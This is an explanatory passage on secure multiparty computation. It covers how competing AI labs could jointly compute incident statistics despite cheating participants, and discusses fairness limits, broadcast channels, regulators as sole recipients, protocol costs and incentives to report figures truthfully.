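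| Statistic | Can any one lab force the same result? | Full security with broadcast | Full security over private links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Highest count over a small range | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Majority vote | No | Possible | Impossible |
| Total capped at 3 or more | Yes | Impossible | Impossible |
| Exact total | No | Impossible | Impossible |

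If the labs allow aborts, they can still compute the majority vote fairly over private links, since Cohen and Lindell proved that broadcast makes no difference to fairness. They cannot compute the totals fairly, even with aborts allowed.

### Accepting a small amount of unfairness

Labs that insist on a total can settle for partial fairness. A protocol is 1/*p*-secure if no efficient observer can distinguish it from the fair clerk with an advantage of more than 1/*p* plus a negligible amount. With *p* = 100, the probability that cheaters cause harm beyond what the clerk allows is at most about 1%.

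*Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) introduced this definition. Its protocols work for two parties if either the number of possible entries or the number of possible results is reasonably small, so two labs can use them to total modest counts. According to Beimel and colleagues, these protocols keep the entries private, and a cheater can only bias the result.

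Beimel and colleagues extend the idea to larger groups in which at least half but fewer than two-thirds of the labs cheat. This covers four labs with two cheaters, but not three labs with two. Their protocols also have a secret switching round, and a cheater can do harm only by guessing it. Making a correct guess unlikely enough takes a very large number of rounds. If each lab has *d* possible entries, the bound is *p* × *d*^(*n*·2^*t*) rounds.

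For four labs, two cheaters, yes-or-no entries and *p* = 10, the protocol needs 655,360 rounds. At a tenth of a second per round, counting the "yes" entries would take about 18 hours, which would be practical once a quarter. If the entries were counts from 0 to 50, the labs would need about 2 × 10^28 rounds. In a second protocol, the number of rounds depends on the number of possible results instead, but computing the total of four such counts would still take about five quadrillion rounds.

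The larger protocols also lose other guarantees. In the first, cheaters can learn more about the honest labs' entries than the result reveals. The second sometimes gives the honest labs a result that does not match their entries, and Beimel and colleagues do not know whether it keeps those entries private. They also prove that no general method is efficient when the number of participants can grow without limit.

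### If the honest majority turns out not to exist

Labs that expect an honest majority may still want some protection if they are wrong, but ordinary honest-majority protocols offer none. If five labs use Shamir's scheme and plan for two cheaters, three colluding labs can read each of the other two labs' counts, whereas from the total alone they could work out only the sum of those two counts. Protocols designed for any number of cheaters keep the counts private, but they provide only security with abort, even when just one lab cheats.

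In *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation*, Ishai, Katz and colleagues (2010) asked whether one protocol could provide full security with an honest majority and security with abort otherwise. They proved that this is impossible for functions in general, but found weaker combinations that are possible.

Gordon and Katz describe one such fallback guarantee. If a majority of the labs cheat, the cheaters can do no more than they could if a fair clerk let them submit different entries several times and answered each time. The number of extra answers is at most proportional to the number of cheaters.

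When the labs compute a total, the repeated answers tell the cheaters nothing new, because subtracting their own entries from each answer always leaves the same sum for the honest labs. But the cheaters can learn this sum before choosing their final entries, so the total that the honest labs receive may be biased.

A threshold question is less private under this fallback (another derivation). Suppose three of five labs cheat, and the question is whether the total is at least 75. If the cheaters enter a combined 0, then 25, then 50, they learn whether the two honest labs together had at least 75, 50 or 25 incidents. With enough tries they could find the exact sum, although the labs may have chosen a threshold question to avoid disclosing it.

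## Does it help to add a neutral server or to give the result to one recipient?

Two labs that lack an honest majority can try to create one by adding a server run by an outside organisation as a third participant. They do not have to trust the server as fully as they would trust the clerk. It may cheat, as long as it does not collude with either lab and at most one of the three participants cheats.

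With a neutral server and a broadcast channel, two labs can use Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol to compute every function with full security, including the total that they cannot compute fairly by themselves. *On the Power of an Honest Majority in Three-Party Computation Without Broadcast* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, over private links alone, two labs can compute a function with full security with the server's help if and only if they can do so without it.

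### Replacing the server with two copies

The proof shows how the labs can remove the server. Suppose labs A and B have a fully secure protocol that uses a server which submits no entry and receives no result. Each lab can instead run its own copy of the server's program. A's copy exchanges messages only with A and behaves as if B had stopped sending messages, and B's copy does the reverse.

A cheating server could run both copies itself and treat the labs in exactly this way (a split-brain attack), and the original protocol has to withstand that. The server has no entry that could influence the result, so A and B must still get the right result under this attack. They therefore also get it when they run the copies themselves.

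The labs must also be safe from each other. If A tampers with its copy of the server, it does no more harm than it could have done in the original protocol by ignoring the real server and using a tampered copy. The real server would then receive nothing from A and would behave just like B's copy.

Adding a server therefore doesn't change what two labs can compute with full security. They can find out which of them had more incidents, but not their exact total.

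The server helps if the labs accept that the protocol may abort. It gives them an honest majority, so they can then compute any function, including their total, fairly over private links.

It also matters that the server receives no result. A can send B a number over their private link, but if the server has to receive the same number, the three participants need a broadcast channel.

### Coin flips with a server

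The labs cannot use the server to flip a perfectly fair coin either. Alon and colleagues show that in a protocol with *r* rounds, one of the three participants can always achieve a bias of order 1/*r*, so no such protocol can limit all three to a bias of 1/*r*².

If the server can bias the coin only slightly, the two copies give the labs a two-party coin flip that is almost as good. A generalisation of Cleve's theorem then shows that one of the labs can bias it by order 1/*r*. The two-party protocol of Moran, Naor and Segev already limits the bias to that order without a server, so adding one doesn't improve the order.

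They are still better off than three participants who all need the coin, because a single cheater among those three can fix the outcome almost completely using the ring attack of Cohen and colleagues.

### Telling each lab only its own rank

The ring attack relies on all honest labs having the same output, but the split-brain attack covers functions that give different labs different results. Suppose labs A, B and C each want to learn only how many of the others had more incidents than they did, with incident counts capped at 50. It follows from the theorem of Alon and colleagues that they cannot do this with full security over private links if one of them may cheat.

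C behaves towards A as if it had 0 incidents and had heard nothing from B, and towards B as if it had 50 incidents and had heard nothing from A.

A cannot distinguish this from a case where C is honest with 0 incidents and B is cheating. In that case C cannot have had more incidents than A, so A must learn that at most one lab had more than it did. B cannot distinguish this from a case where C is honest with 50 incidents and A is cheating. If B had 49 incidents, it must therefore learn that at least one lab had more.

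With the clerk, C would have to choose a single count without knowing A's or B's, and no choice works in every case. If A has 49 incidents and B has 50, C's count cannot be 50, or A would learn that two labs had more. If A has 0 and B has 49, C's count has to be 50, or B would learn that no lab had more.

### When only a regulator gets the result

If only one body, such as a regulator, receives the statistic, fairness is no longer an issue, because no other honest participant expects a result. Guaranteed output is still an issue, because a lab may try to keep the regulator from getting the statistic.

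Giving the result to one recipient helps with some functions. Three labs that each enter yes or no cannot guarantee the parity of their answers if two or three of them are to receive it, but Alon and colleagues show that they can if only one does. The labs run a fair protocol, and if a cheater stops it, the recipient flips a coin. The cheater could have had the same effect by giving a random answer to a trusted clerk who computed the parity. Two recipients could not do this because they would have to agree on the result of the coin flip.

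The same method works for two labs and a regulator if each lab can choose its entry, perhaps at random, in a way that makes the probability of every result the same whatever the other lab enters. This is a derivation. The condition holds for the alarm, the highest count, which lab had more incidents, and whether the total reaches any given threshold. For example, with a cap of 50, either lab can force a "yes" for thresholds up to 50 by entering 50, and a "no" for higher ones by entering 0.

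Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2012), in *Information-Theoretically Secure Three-Party Computation with One Corrupted Party*, give a direct protocol for another such function, the number of positions in which two lists differ. Two labs that ran the same 100 safety tests could use it to tell a regulator how many of the tests one lab passed and the other failed. In the pass-or-fail case, it amounts to the following:

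1. A picks a random list of 100 zeros and ones and a random order for the tests, and sends both to B.
2. Each lab writes its results as zeros and ones, flips those at the positions where the random list has a one, puts them in the random order and sends them to the regulator.
3. The regulator counts the positions in which the two lists differ.

Both labs flip the same positions, so the count is correct, and the regulator does not learn which tests are involved. Anything a cheating lab sends is equivalent to a list of results it could have entered.

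### Why the regulator cannot get an exact total

Suppose A has had 12 incidents and B has had 30. A could send B a random number, say 100, and send the regulator 12 + 100 = 112. B would send the regulator 30 − 100, which is 81 modulo 151. The regulator would add the two and get 193, which is 42 modulo 151.

If the labs may enter any number from 0 to 150 and the regulator only wants the total modulo 151, this is fully secure against one cheater. But it does not enforce a cap of 50. A could send 82 instead of 112, in effect entering −18 incidents, and the regulator would get a total of 12, which is less than B's count alone.

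No other protocol solves this over private links. The proof uses a method Alon and colleagues applied to a different function. It starts with a cheating regulator that sends nothing to the real B. The regulator simulates a copy of B that has 0 incidents and has received no messages from A, and otherwise follows the protocol with A. The next step is to work out what total the regulator's program computes.

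- The program would receive the same messages if the regulator were honest and B had made a split-brain attack. The total must then be A's count plus some number from 0 to 50, which B chose without knowing A's count.
- It would also receive the same messages if B were honest with 0 incidents and A were cheating. The total must then be at most 50.

If A's count is 50, both conditions hold only if B's number is 0. Since B's number cannot depend on A's count, it is always 0, so the program always outputs A's exact count. The cheating regulator learns that A had 12 incidents, while the clerk would have revealed only the total of 42.

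### Which functions survive

In *On Secure Computation of Solitary Output Functionalities with and Without Broadcast*, Alon and Omri (2023) determined which functions a single recipient can get when there are three participants, one cheater and no broadcast channel. Their analysis covers functions with at most three possible results, or any number of results if the recipient has no entry of its own, as with a regulator. In both cases the set of possible entries has to be small. They conclude that few interesting functions can be computed with full security. In the examples that do work, a single cheating lab can decide the result or make it random.

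The proofs of the negative results adapt the ring of six programs that Fischer and colleagues used in their impossibility proof for broadcast. Neighbouring programs no longer have to agree, because only the regulator's programs have an output. But any two neighbours could still be the honest participants, with one cheater simulating the other four. Each regulator program sits between a program for A and one for B, so its output must be one that the clerk could have produced if A were cheating and also if B were. A cheating regulator can also run both copies of its own program, and must not learn more from their outputs than from the clerk's single result. The proof for the total makes the same comparisons with a shorter chain of programs.

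### A regulator that colludes with a lab

If the regulator may collude with one of two labs, there is no honest majority. *On Fully Secure MPC with Solitary Output* (Halevi, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) shows that some functions then cannot be computed with full security, even with a broadcast channel.

In their main example, labs A and B each enter 1, 2 or 3, which could stand for three types of failure. The regulator learns the type if both labs enter the same one, and otherwise learns only that their answers differ. If A chooses at random, a regulator colluding with B can use the clerk to test one type, so it can be certain of A's answer only a third of the time.

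In a real protocol, the colluders can test more than one entry. The regulator must be able to finish with either lab if the other drops out. At some point, the regulator and B can compute something about A's answer, while the regulator and A cannot yet compute anything about B's. If B drops out then, A and the regulator have to finish with a default value for B. The colluders then have results for two different entries against the same answer from A. Halevi and colleagues call this "double-dipping".

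This attack doesn't work on the exact total, because the colluders learn nothing new from a second result. They can already work out B's count from the first by subtraction. Halevi and colleagues prove that the regulator can get any function for which one of the labs has a fully revealing entry, meaning one that would let the regulator work out the other lab's entry from the result. In a total, every entry is fully revealing (a derivation). **For the total, a broadcast channel helps more than an honest majority.** With a broadcast channel, the regulator can get the exact total of two labs even if it may collude with either of them, but without one it cannot, even if at most one participant cheats.

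The functions that the labs could compute fairly among themselves also work, as do those for which at least one lab can fix the probabilities of the results by choosing its entry at random.

Small changes to the rules can again determine what the regulator can learn. Suppose two labs each list the attack methods that have worked on their models, and the regulator wants to know which methods appear on both lists. If every list must have the same fixed length, the regulator can learn how many methods the lists share but not which ones. Learning which ones becomes possible if the labs may also submit shorter lists, including an empty one, or longer lists, up to the full catalogue.

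For yes-or-no functions where both labs have the same number of possible entries, Halevi and colleagues conjecture that a regulator can get the result of almost any such function. They base this on experiments with up to 300 possible entries per lab. If both labs want the result, they can compute almost none of these functions fairly.

### Odd and even catalogues

Alon, Omri and Venkitasubramaniam (2023) determined for which yes-or-no functions of two labs' entries a regulator can get the result with full security when any two of the three participants may cheat. Like the condition for two labs in the previous section, theirs depends on the function's table of zeros and ones. The regulator cannot get the result with full security if some weighted sum of the rows and some weighted sum of the columns both consist entirely of ones, with each set of weights adding up to less than 1. Otherwise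 it can, assuming that oblivious transfer, a standard cryptographic tool, exists. The theorem applies only when the set of possible entries is small.

One application is checking whether two labs' lists have nothing in common. Suppose the catalogue has *n* attack methods and each lab must list at least one but not all of them. Whether this check can be computed then depends only on whether *n* is even.

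We can check this for small catalogues. The only weights that produce all ones are 1 for lists of odd length and −1 for lists of even length. With three methods, there are three lists of length one and three of length two, so the weights add up to 3 − 3 = 0 and the function is impossible. With four methods, they add up to 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, so it is possible. The labs could therefore fix a catalogue of three by adding a fictitious fourth method. Allowing empty lists would also work, because either lab could then force the answer "nothing in common".

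### More than three participants

The server theorem covers two labs and one server, and both characterisations for a single recipient cover three participants. The negative results often extend to larger groups if we treat several participants as one. For example, four labs cannot give a regulator their exact total over private links if two of the five participants may cheat. If they could, two labs could do the same by each playing two of the four labs.

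The positive results need new protocols. Alon, Omri and Venkitasubramaniam give one for *m* labs and a recipient. It works if any *k* of the labs can fix the probabilities of the results and *k* is at most (*m* + 1)/2, and it withstands up to *m* − *k* + 1 cheaters. The labs compute shares of the result, and whenever a cheater stops the run, they remove the cheater and start again. Once *k* labs have dropped out, the recipient draws those labs' entries at random.

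Over private links, four participants can compute any function with full security if at most one of them cheats. The four could be two labs and two servers, or three labs and one server or regulator. Adding a fourth participant can make more difference than adding a third, so two labs looking for outside help should recruit two servers, run by organisations that will not collude with each other or with either lab.

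## How can labs obtain a broadcast channel, and what remains of the limits then?

Labs can also avoid the restrictions without recruiting anyone. The impossibility results for private links assume that the labs start with only those links. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the labs first go through a secure setup phase, they can build a broadcast channel that works no matter how many of them cheat.

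The usual choice is a public-key setup, after which all labs hold the same list of public keys for checking one another's signatures.

### Chains of signatures

Dolev and Strong (1983), in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, gave a procedure that turns such a list into a broadcast channel. It takes *t* + 1 rounds:

1. In the first round, the sender signs its number and sends it to all the others.
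2. A lab accepts a number in round *k* only if it arrives with valid signatures from *k* different labs, starting with the sender's.
3. A lab that accepts a new number adds its own signature and sends the number to all the others in the next round.
4. After the last round, a lab that has accepted exactly one number keeps it. A lab that has accepted none, or more than one, uses a default.

Suppose A, B and C are about to reveal their total with Shamir's scheme and hold the shares 63, 77 and 91. C should broadcast 91, but it sends a signed 91 to A and a signed 75 to B.

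| | A has accepted | B has accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After round 1 | 91, signed by C | 75, signed by C |
| After round 2 | 91, and 75 signed by C and B | 75, and 91 signed by C and A |

Both labs now hold two numbers signed by C, so both ignore C. They can still compute the total of 49 from their own two shares.

Without signatures, A could not tell whether C had sent B a different number or B had invented one. If C signs what it sends, B would have to forge C's signature to invent a number, so when C is honest and B cheats, A never sees a valid chain of signatures for any number but 91. If C signs two different numbers, they also prove its guilt to anyone else with C's public key.

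The procedure needs more rounds when more labs may cheat. Suppose C and D both cheat in a group of five, and C sends everyone a signed 91. If the procedure ended after two rounds, D could use the second to send A alone a 75 signed by C and D. A would then have two numbers and the other honest labs only one. In a third round, A can pass the 75 on. C and D cannot use that round to give a new number to one honest lab alone, because a number sent then needs three signatures, and at least one must come from an honest lab that has sent the number to everyone.

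Dolev and Strong also proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that agreement takes at least *t* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case, whatever the messages contain. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, the procedure needs deadlines as well as keys, and its traffic is on the order of *n*²*t* words. That is very little for a handful of labs.

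The labs should also include a label in everything they sign, such as the quarter and the number of the broadcast. Otherwise C could reuse a signed message from one quarter in the next. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, by Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin, covers the case where nothing ties a message to a particular run. It shows that if a third or more may cheat, no protocol stays secure for even two simultaneous runs, and a protocol that makes no random choices and takes *r* rounds stays secure for at most 2*r* − 1 runs in a row, which is three for a two-round broadcast.

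### Every statistic, if most labs are honest

Cohen summarises known results showing that an honest majority with a broadcast channel or a trusted setup can compute every function with full security. Three labs with one cheater can therefore compute their exact total, their median or a full ranking, none of which they could guarantee over private links alone. They no longer need a ceiling on the total or a "withdraw" entry.

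In return, the labs have to assume that nobody can forge a signature. The protocols for dominated functions with an honest majority don't need this assumption. Labs that want to avoid the assumption can use a method by Pfitzmann and Waidner, which needs a working broadcast channel only during setup. Afterwards the labs can broadcast over private links, even if the cheaters have unlimited computing power.

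### Does the setup bring the trusted clerk back?

Relying on a list of keys brings back a trusted party only in part, and how much depends on how the labs get the list. Whoever helps with the list never receives an incident count. A cheating lab can choose its own key in any way, as long as all honest labs have the same key on record for it.

The simplest method is a meeting where a representative of each lab reads out its public key, or a short fingerprint of it, and everyone writes it down. The meeting serves as a broadcast channel, which the labs need only once, and they don't have to trust an outsider. They do have to be sure that each speaker represents the lab they claim to represent.

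With a certificate authority, an organisation that signs statements about which key belongs to whom, the labs don't have to travel to exchange keys. But the authority is a third party, and it can do damage. If it certifies two keys for C, C can sign 91 with one and 75 with the other. A then rejects the chain that B forwards because C's signature on it doesn't match the key A has on record, and the two honest labs end up with different numbers. The authority could also certify a key of its own in A's name and sign messages as A.

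A and B can protect themselves against the first trick by comparing certificates, because two valid certificates for C suggest that either C or the authority is cheating. Labs that already use certificates to secure their private links don't have to trust anyone new.

The third method, the detectable key exchange of Fitzi and colleagues, involves no outsider. A single cheater can make it fail, but only before the labs have entered any private data.

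### One undisturbed exchange is enough

The labs need the exchange to succeed only once and can then use the result for every statistic. In their work on dishonest minorities, Fitzi and colleagues separate this setup from its later use. What an honest participant sends during the setup does not depend on the figures it will enter afterwards, so the labs can complete the setup before they know those figures. Once an attempt succeeds, the labs have a broadcast channel, and they keep it despite later cheating as long as no more than *t* labs cheat.

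Fitzi and colleagues call this a "lunch-time attack" against the adversary, since the honest participants need only a short period in which the adversary does not cheat. They had in mind computer viruses, which tend to infect many servers at once and then disappear for a while. The operators could also force such a period by restarting the servers.

For competing labs, this changes the example of the lab that stops the run after its bad quarters. C let the exchange succeed in the first quarter, when it had only 7 incidents. If the labs keep those keys, C can no longer prevent a result in the third quarter, when it has 31. All eight quarters then get a total, and if C enters its true counts, the average is the correct 59 instead of 53. C can still refuse to enter a count, but A and B will both know that C is missing. (This is a derivation from the two results.)

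C could instead disrupt every exchange from the beginning, so the method does not contradict the impossibility theorem. But C would have to decide to do so before knowing whether the coming quarters will be bad. After a few failures in a row, the honest labs would also have good reason to insist on a meeting.

Once the labs have a broadcast channel, they can use it to distribute replacement keys when old ones expire, instead of repeating the setup. The version that withstands unlimited computing power prepares for a fixed number of broadcasts. The labs can make that number large because, as it increases, the number of broadcasts they must simulate during setup grows only logarithmically.

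### Other ways to make everyone hear the same thing

Labs can also obtain broadcast without keys. In 2000, Fitzi and Maurer considered a network in which every group of three participants shares a channel, so that a sender can reach any two others at once and cannot tell them different things. This is enough for broadcast to the whole group if and only if fewer than half cheat. For three labs, such a channel is already a broadcast channel. Five labs would need ten, one for each possible trio. *Byzantine Agreement with Faulty Majority using Bounded Broadcast* (2000) examines what channels that connect more than three participants can do.

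An outside source of randomness can also help, but a public stream of random bits is not enough. Fitzi and colleagues describe a source that repeatedly gives three participants, A, B and C, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in random order, one each, without revealing what the others received. If C wants to send "yes" to A and B, it must also list the draws in which it received 0, and if it wants to send "no", those in which it received 1.

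If C pads a list with other draws, the list will soon include one in which the recipient received the number C claims to have had. So to tell A "yes" and B "no", C must give them two genuine lists. A then finds the draws on its list in which it received 1. C had 0 in those, so B must have had 2. A can name to B many of these draws that are not on B's list, which convinces B to switch to "yes". If C honestly said "no" to both, A cannot fake this evidence. A knows in which draws it received 1, but not whether B had 2 or 0 in them, so about half of its guesses would be wrong.

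If every trio of labs has such a source, the labs can broadcast and compute any function as long as fewer than half of them cheat. The source receives no incident counts, but the labs must trust it not to pass its draws on to a cheater.

### Bulletin boards and blockchains

A public bulletin board, where everyone can read everything posted, is a broadcast channel that keeps its messages. The labs could use an existing blockchain as their board. Bhadauria, Chiang and colleagues point out in *Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC* that running such a board over ordinary connections itself requires an honest majority. The labs would then depend on most of the board's operators being honest, however many of the labs themselves cheat.

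Bitcoin's assumption is about computing power. It uses proof of work, in which participants called miners compete to add entries to a public record by using computing power. According to *Lecture 9*, a set of university course notes on Byzantine broadcast, everyone agrees on the record if honest miners control most of the computing power used for mining. Proof of work suits a system that anybody can join under any number of names, but it is less suitable for a closed group of labs, because one lab with more computing power than all the others combined could control the system.

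A bulletin board can help the labs achieve fairness without an honest majority, which a plain broadcast channel cannot do. Bhadauria and colleagues cite work by Choudhuri and colleagues that combines a board with witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with a certain kind of proof can open it. Roughly, the labs compute a locked version of their total, which opens only with proof that a release code has appeared on the board. C cannot get that proof without posting the code, and once C posts it, A and B can open the total too. Even two labs could compute their total fairly this way, with the board in effect serving as a third participant that they trust to be honest.

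Bhadauria and colleagues ask how little work an honest majority needs to do. In their protocol, the labs post encrypted figures, and a series of committees computes on them without decrypting. Each of these committees needs only one honest member, who can show where on the board another member took an incorrect step. Only the committee that decrypts the result needs an honest majority, and its members do the same small amount of work however complicated the function is. A group of labs with too many cheaters could therefore have an outside committee with an honest majority do the decryption and still be sure of a result.

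### Broadcasting in only some of the rounds

Since simulating a broadcast takes several rounds, cryptographers have asked how many of a protocol's rounds really need one. Cohen, Garay and Zikas (2020), in *Broadcast-Optimal Two-Round MPC*, settled this for protocols with two rounds and any number of cheaters:

| Rounds with broadcast | Best guarantee for every function |
| --- | --- |
| Both | Identified abort |
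| Only the second | All honest labs receive the result or all abort, but they may not learn who cheated |
| Only the first | Some honest labs may receive the result while others abort |
| Neither | The same as with only the first |

Broadcast matters more in the second round because the labs have no time afterwards to check whether they received the same messages. If C can send a good final message to A and a bad one to B, only A gets the result. To identify the cheater, the labs need broadcast in the first round too, because otherwise they cannot tell a lab that received a bad message from one that falsely says it did.

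The negative results hold even if the labs have exchanged keys or any other related data beforehand. Keys let the labs simulate a broadcast, but this takes two rounds if at least one lab may cheat, and the protocol has only two rounds in total.

None of these combinations guarantees a result. Guaranteeing output against cheaters with unlimited computing power requires four rounds, and four are enough. *Information-Theoretic Broadcast-Optimal MPC* (Ciampi, Damgård and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second and third rounds must use broadcast. If three labs with one possible cheater replaced every round of such a protocol with a two-round signed broadcast, they would need eight rounds, which would fit within a working day at an hour per round.

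### What a broadcast channel cannot repair

Cleve's theorem applies to any kind of channel, so the labs still cannot fairly compute some functions, including the total, once half or more of them may cheat.

The labs can still guarantee a result for tasks where a small bias does no harm. *Guaranteed Output in O(√n) Rounds for Round-Robin Sampling Protocols* (2025) covers protocols in which participants take turns contributing randomness to a shared random value, and converts them into versions that guarantee an output even if all but one participant cheats. The number of broadcast rounds grows with the square root of the number of participants, whereas with most earlier techniques it grew at least in proportion to that number. Cheaters can bias the value somewhat, which is unavoidable by Cleve's theorem, but the paper shows that this bias is harmless in the applications it considers. The method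 does not suit incident totals, because a biased total is wrong.

Even a common list of keys does not let labs synchronise their clocks reliably if a third or more of them may cheat, according to conference slides by Fitzi and colleagues. Labs whose clocks disagree therefore also cannot rely on keys to start a protocol at exactly the same moment. But with keys they can still broadcast despite slightly different starting times, however many of them cheat.

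### Networks without deadlines

On an asynchronous network, messages between honest labs arrive eventually, but nobody knows when. Signatures then cannot guarantee that three labs will agree on a number if one of them cheats. A and B cannot wait for a lab that may never answer, so each must be prepared to finish after hearing only from C. If C is the cheater and the messages between A and B are slow, C can sign 91 for A and 75 for B, and both will finish before they can compare. They will catch C later, but only after accepting different numbers.

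To rule this out, any two groups of *n* − *t* labs must share an honest member. Two such groups share at least *n* − 2*t* labs, so *n* − 2*t* must exceed *t*, which means fewer than a third of the labs may cheat. With four labs and one cheater, any two groups of three share at least two labs, at least one of them honest.

Even when fewer than a third of the labs could cheat, they may get the wrong total without anyone cheating. Suppose a fourth lab, D, has 20 incidents, so the true total is 12 + 30 + 7 + 20 = 69. The labs can wait for only three counts. If B's connection is slow, they agree on 39, which leaves out B's 30 incidents. A cheater that can delay B's messages can cause this on purpose.

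The alarm suffers as well. Over private links with deadlines, cheaters can set off a false alarm but cannot suppress an honest lab's real one. Without deadlines, the labs may finish before the "yes" of the only lab that has seen the failure arrives. (Both points are derivations from the *n* − *t* rule.)

Labs computing a quarterly statistic, such as an incident total, can avoid most of this trouble with generous deadlines, because they can wait an hour for each round of messages. A lab that is offline for longer than the deadline will count as a cheater for that run, so the labs should allow for technical failures as well as cheating when they choose *t*.

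### What recent protocols assume

Most protocols available to developers today do not guarantee an output. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey with benchmarks of the main protocol families, that most provide only security with abort, so cheaters can repeatedly block them.

Protocols that guarantee an output against any minority of cheaters usually assume a broadcast channel, as *SLIDE* does. Garay, Givens and Ostrovsky (2025) call this the typical assumption for protocols that are secure however much computing power the cheaters have.

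*SLIDE* needs the broadcast channel so that all honest labs have the same two public lists, because its way of dealing with cheaters fails if the lists differ. One list names exposed cheaters, and the other names pairs in dispute, where at least one of the two must be cheating. Whenever a check fails, the labs add an entry to one of the lists and repeat only the current segment of the computation. A lab in dispute with *t* + 1 others must be a cheater, since those others cannot all be cheating. Labs in dispute stop sending each other messages directly and go through a third lab, which has to side with one of them if something goes wrong again.

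In the protocol of Jutla, Manohar and Roy (2025), honest participants get the correct result if fewer than half of all participants cheat, but their figures stay private only if fewer than a third do. Seven labs could therefore get a correct total with up to three cheaters among them, but their figures would stay private only with up to two. In place of a broadcast channel, the protocol relies on a preprocessing phase that prepares random data for the participants.

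Protocols for asynchronous networks tolerate fewer cheaters. *DumboMix* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets a group of servers collect messages from many senders and publish them in random order. Output is guaranteed if at most (*n* − 1)/3 of the *n* servers, rounded down, cheat. With that few cheaters, labs can build their own broadcast channel instead of assuming one.

Such guarantees are worth checking closely. HoneyBadgerMPC (2019) was the first practical protocol for general computations on asynchronous networks. But *Dumbo-MPC* (2025) argues that the protocol guarantees an output only in implausibly favourable cases, because cheaters can disrupt its preparatory phase. Meng, Xie and colleagues (2026) add that one of HoneyBadgerMPC's building blocks tacitly assumes a network with deadlines. *Dumbo-MPC* avoids the problem, and Meng and colleagues propose a more practical protocol with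 the same guarantee.

### What they cost

*SLIDE* reports detailed measurements, but not for the version with guaranteed output. On simulated long-distance links with a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds, its core took 0.3 seconds to shuffle 16 numbers and about six minutes to shuffle 262,144. Nearly all of the six minutes went to preparation that participants can do before they have any data, and the shuffle itself took 0.8 seconds. These times are for participants who follow the rules. According to the paper, protection against cheaters should add only a modest constant factor, but this was not measured.

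Computing speed is not a problem when only a few labs take part. *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* tested six protocols for three or four participants on a fast local network, and five performed more than a billion multiplications per second. Finding the median of nine labs' counts takes at most 36 comparisons.

The distance between the labs matters more. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* that protocols based on secret sharing have to wait for the network repeatedly, and that each wait between separate organisations can take from a few milliseconds to hundreds. They propose that organisations put their servers close together while each keeps control of its own. Moving to a local network has made some protocols nearly ten times faster, and Liu and colleagues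 gained about another factor of ten on one test by redesigning the software for it. Their experiments also cover only participants who follow the rules.

Labs do not need any of this for a handful of incident counts. A protocol with 1,000 consecutive rounds, each lasting a tenth of a second, would take 100 seconds. Speed could matter more if the labs wanted to analyse large sets of incident reports together, or if many more labs joined. De Viti and colleagues found that protocols designed for an honest majority handle more participants and larger inputs better than those designed for a cheating majority, but that the widely used software is mature mainly for two or three participants.

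Published formulas are a poor guide to how much work these protocols take. Bruneau-Queyreix, Zivojinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing*, implemented seven protocols for sharing secrets on asynchronous networks in a common framework and ran them with honest and with faulty participants. Protocols with similar theoretical complexity often differed greatly in how much work they had to finish before any participant could continue. Labs that want guaranteed output would therefore have to test a candidate protocol on their own connections, with the signed broadcasts included and one participant deliberately misbehaving.

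## Can a correctly computed statistic still mislead or reveal too much?

The guarantees in the previous sections cover the calculation, not the truth of the figures the labs enter. Suppose lab B, which had 30 incidents, enters 0, while A and C truthfully enter 12 and 7. Everyone receives a total of 19 instead of 49. The run was private and fair, nobody blocked it, and 19 is the correct sum of the entries. It also meets the standard of full security, because a trusted clerk would have accepted B's zero too.

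B still learns the true total by adding its own 30 to the 19, which gives 49, while its rivals believe the total is 19. According to *Sharing information with competitors* (Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang, 2018), entering nothing is the best strategy for participants who value knowing what others don't. If all three labs follow it, none of them learns anything.

### Which statistics give a lab a reason to be honest

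Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, studied participants who above all want the right answer, but would also like the others to get a wrong one. For yes-or-no functions of yes-or-no entries, they found exactly two situations in which such a participant gains by lying to the clerk:

- It can undo its own lie. A false entry always flips the parity of the answers, so the liar flips the result back.
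- Its true entry already settles the result. A lab that has seen a failure knows that the alarm should read "yes". It can enter "no" and still know the truth, while the others may receive a false all-clear.

If neither applies to any participant, one that lies cannot always work out the right answer, so each does best by being honest if the others are. A majority vote among three labs meets this condition.

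By the domination theorem, in every non-constant yes-or-no function that three labs can guarantee over private links against one cheater, each lab has an entry that settles the result. All of these functions therefore fail the test. The majority vote passes, but the labs cannot guarantee it. This comparison is an inference from the two papers. For numerical entries, Shoham and Tennenholtz state without proof that the highest and lowest values fail and that every rank in between passes. The total fails, as B's lie shows.

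Six labs with up to two cheaters can do better by asking whether at least two of them have seen the failure. They can guarantee an answer to this question, and it also passes the test. But the test considers only one liar at a time, and two colluding labs that have both seen the failure can enter "no" and still know the true answer.

The clerk can also pay a lab a small amount for entering "yes" to the alarm, which gives a lab that has seen the failure a reason to say so. The payment must be small enough that a lab that has seen nothing would rather learn the right answer than collect the money by entering a false "yes". When the labs' answers are independent, payments cannot get labs to enter true answers for parity. When the answers are correlated, payments can do so for any yes-or-no function, because the clerk can reward a lab when the others' answers are ones that its own answer makes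 more likely. But anyone who finds out which labs were paid for "yes" also learns their answers, so the labs would have to hide the payments too.

All this assumes that a lab's first priority is learning the right answer. A lab that mainly wants the industry to look safe has a reason to understate its count, no matter which statistic is computed.

### Does the domination theorem favour bad evidence?

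When the labs have only private links and a third or more of them may cheat, the only statistics they are guaranteed to receive are those whose value a small group can force by lying. This may mean that the guaranteed results are worth little. For example, if three labs learn that the highest count was 50, the permitted maximum, one of them may have made up that number.

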